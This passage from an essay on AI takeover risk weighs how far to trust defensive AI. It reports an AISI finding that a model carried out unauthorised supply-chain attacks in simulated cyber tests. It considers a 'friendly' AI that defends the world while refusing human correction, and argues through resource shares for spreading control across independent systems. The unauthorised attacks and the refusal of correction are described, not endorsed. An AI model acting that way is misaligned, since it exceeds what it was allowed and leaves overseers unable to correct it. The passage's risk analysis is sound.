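So far the resources have belonged to people and to AI that does what they intend. A leader that uses AI for its defence has to decide how far to trust it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models when told only to complete a cyber test. That result is a reason to hesitate before giving the model control of a national defence network, even though few models would be better at the job.

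Byrnes says that good AI systems might fail to stop bad ones partly because people don't trust the good ones. One extreme option Byrnes considers is a friendly AI that defends the world without accepting correction from people. Such an AI would not have to wait for approval, but if its builders had misjudged its aims, nobody could fix the mistake.

A mistake about alignment would also change which side has more resources. Suppose humans and their AI hold 99% of the world's resources, and people have put 60 percentage points of that under the control of copies of one system. If that system is unaligned, the humans are left with 39%, and Taylor's theorem guarantees nothing to a minority. If they had divided the work among several systems, with no more than 20 points under any one, a single failure would have left them with at least 79%, enough for a guarantee of three-quarters. But this protection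 works only if the systems fail independently, and systems that learned from the same model may share its flaws.
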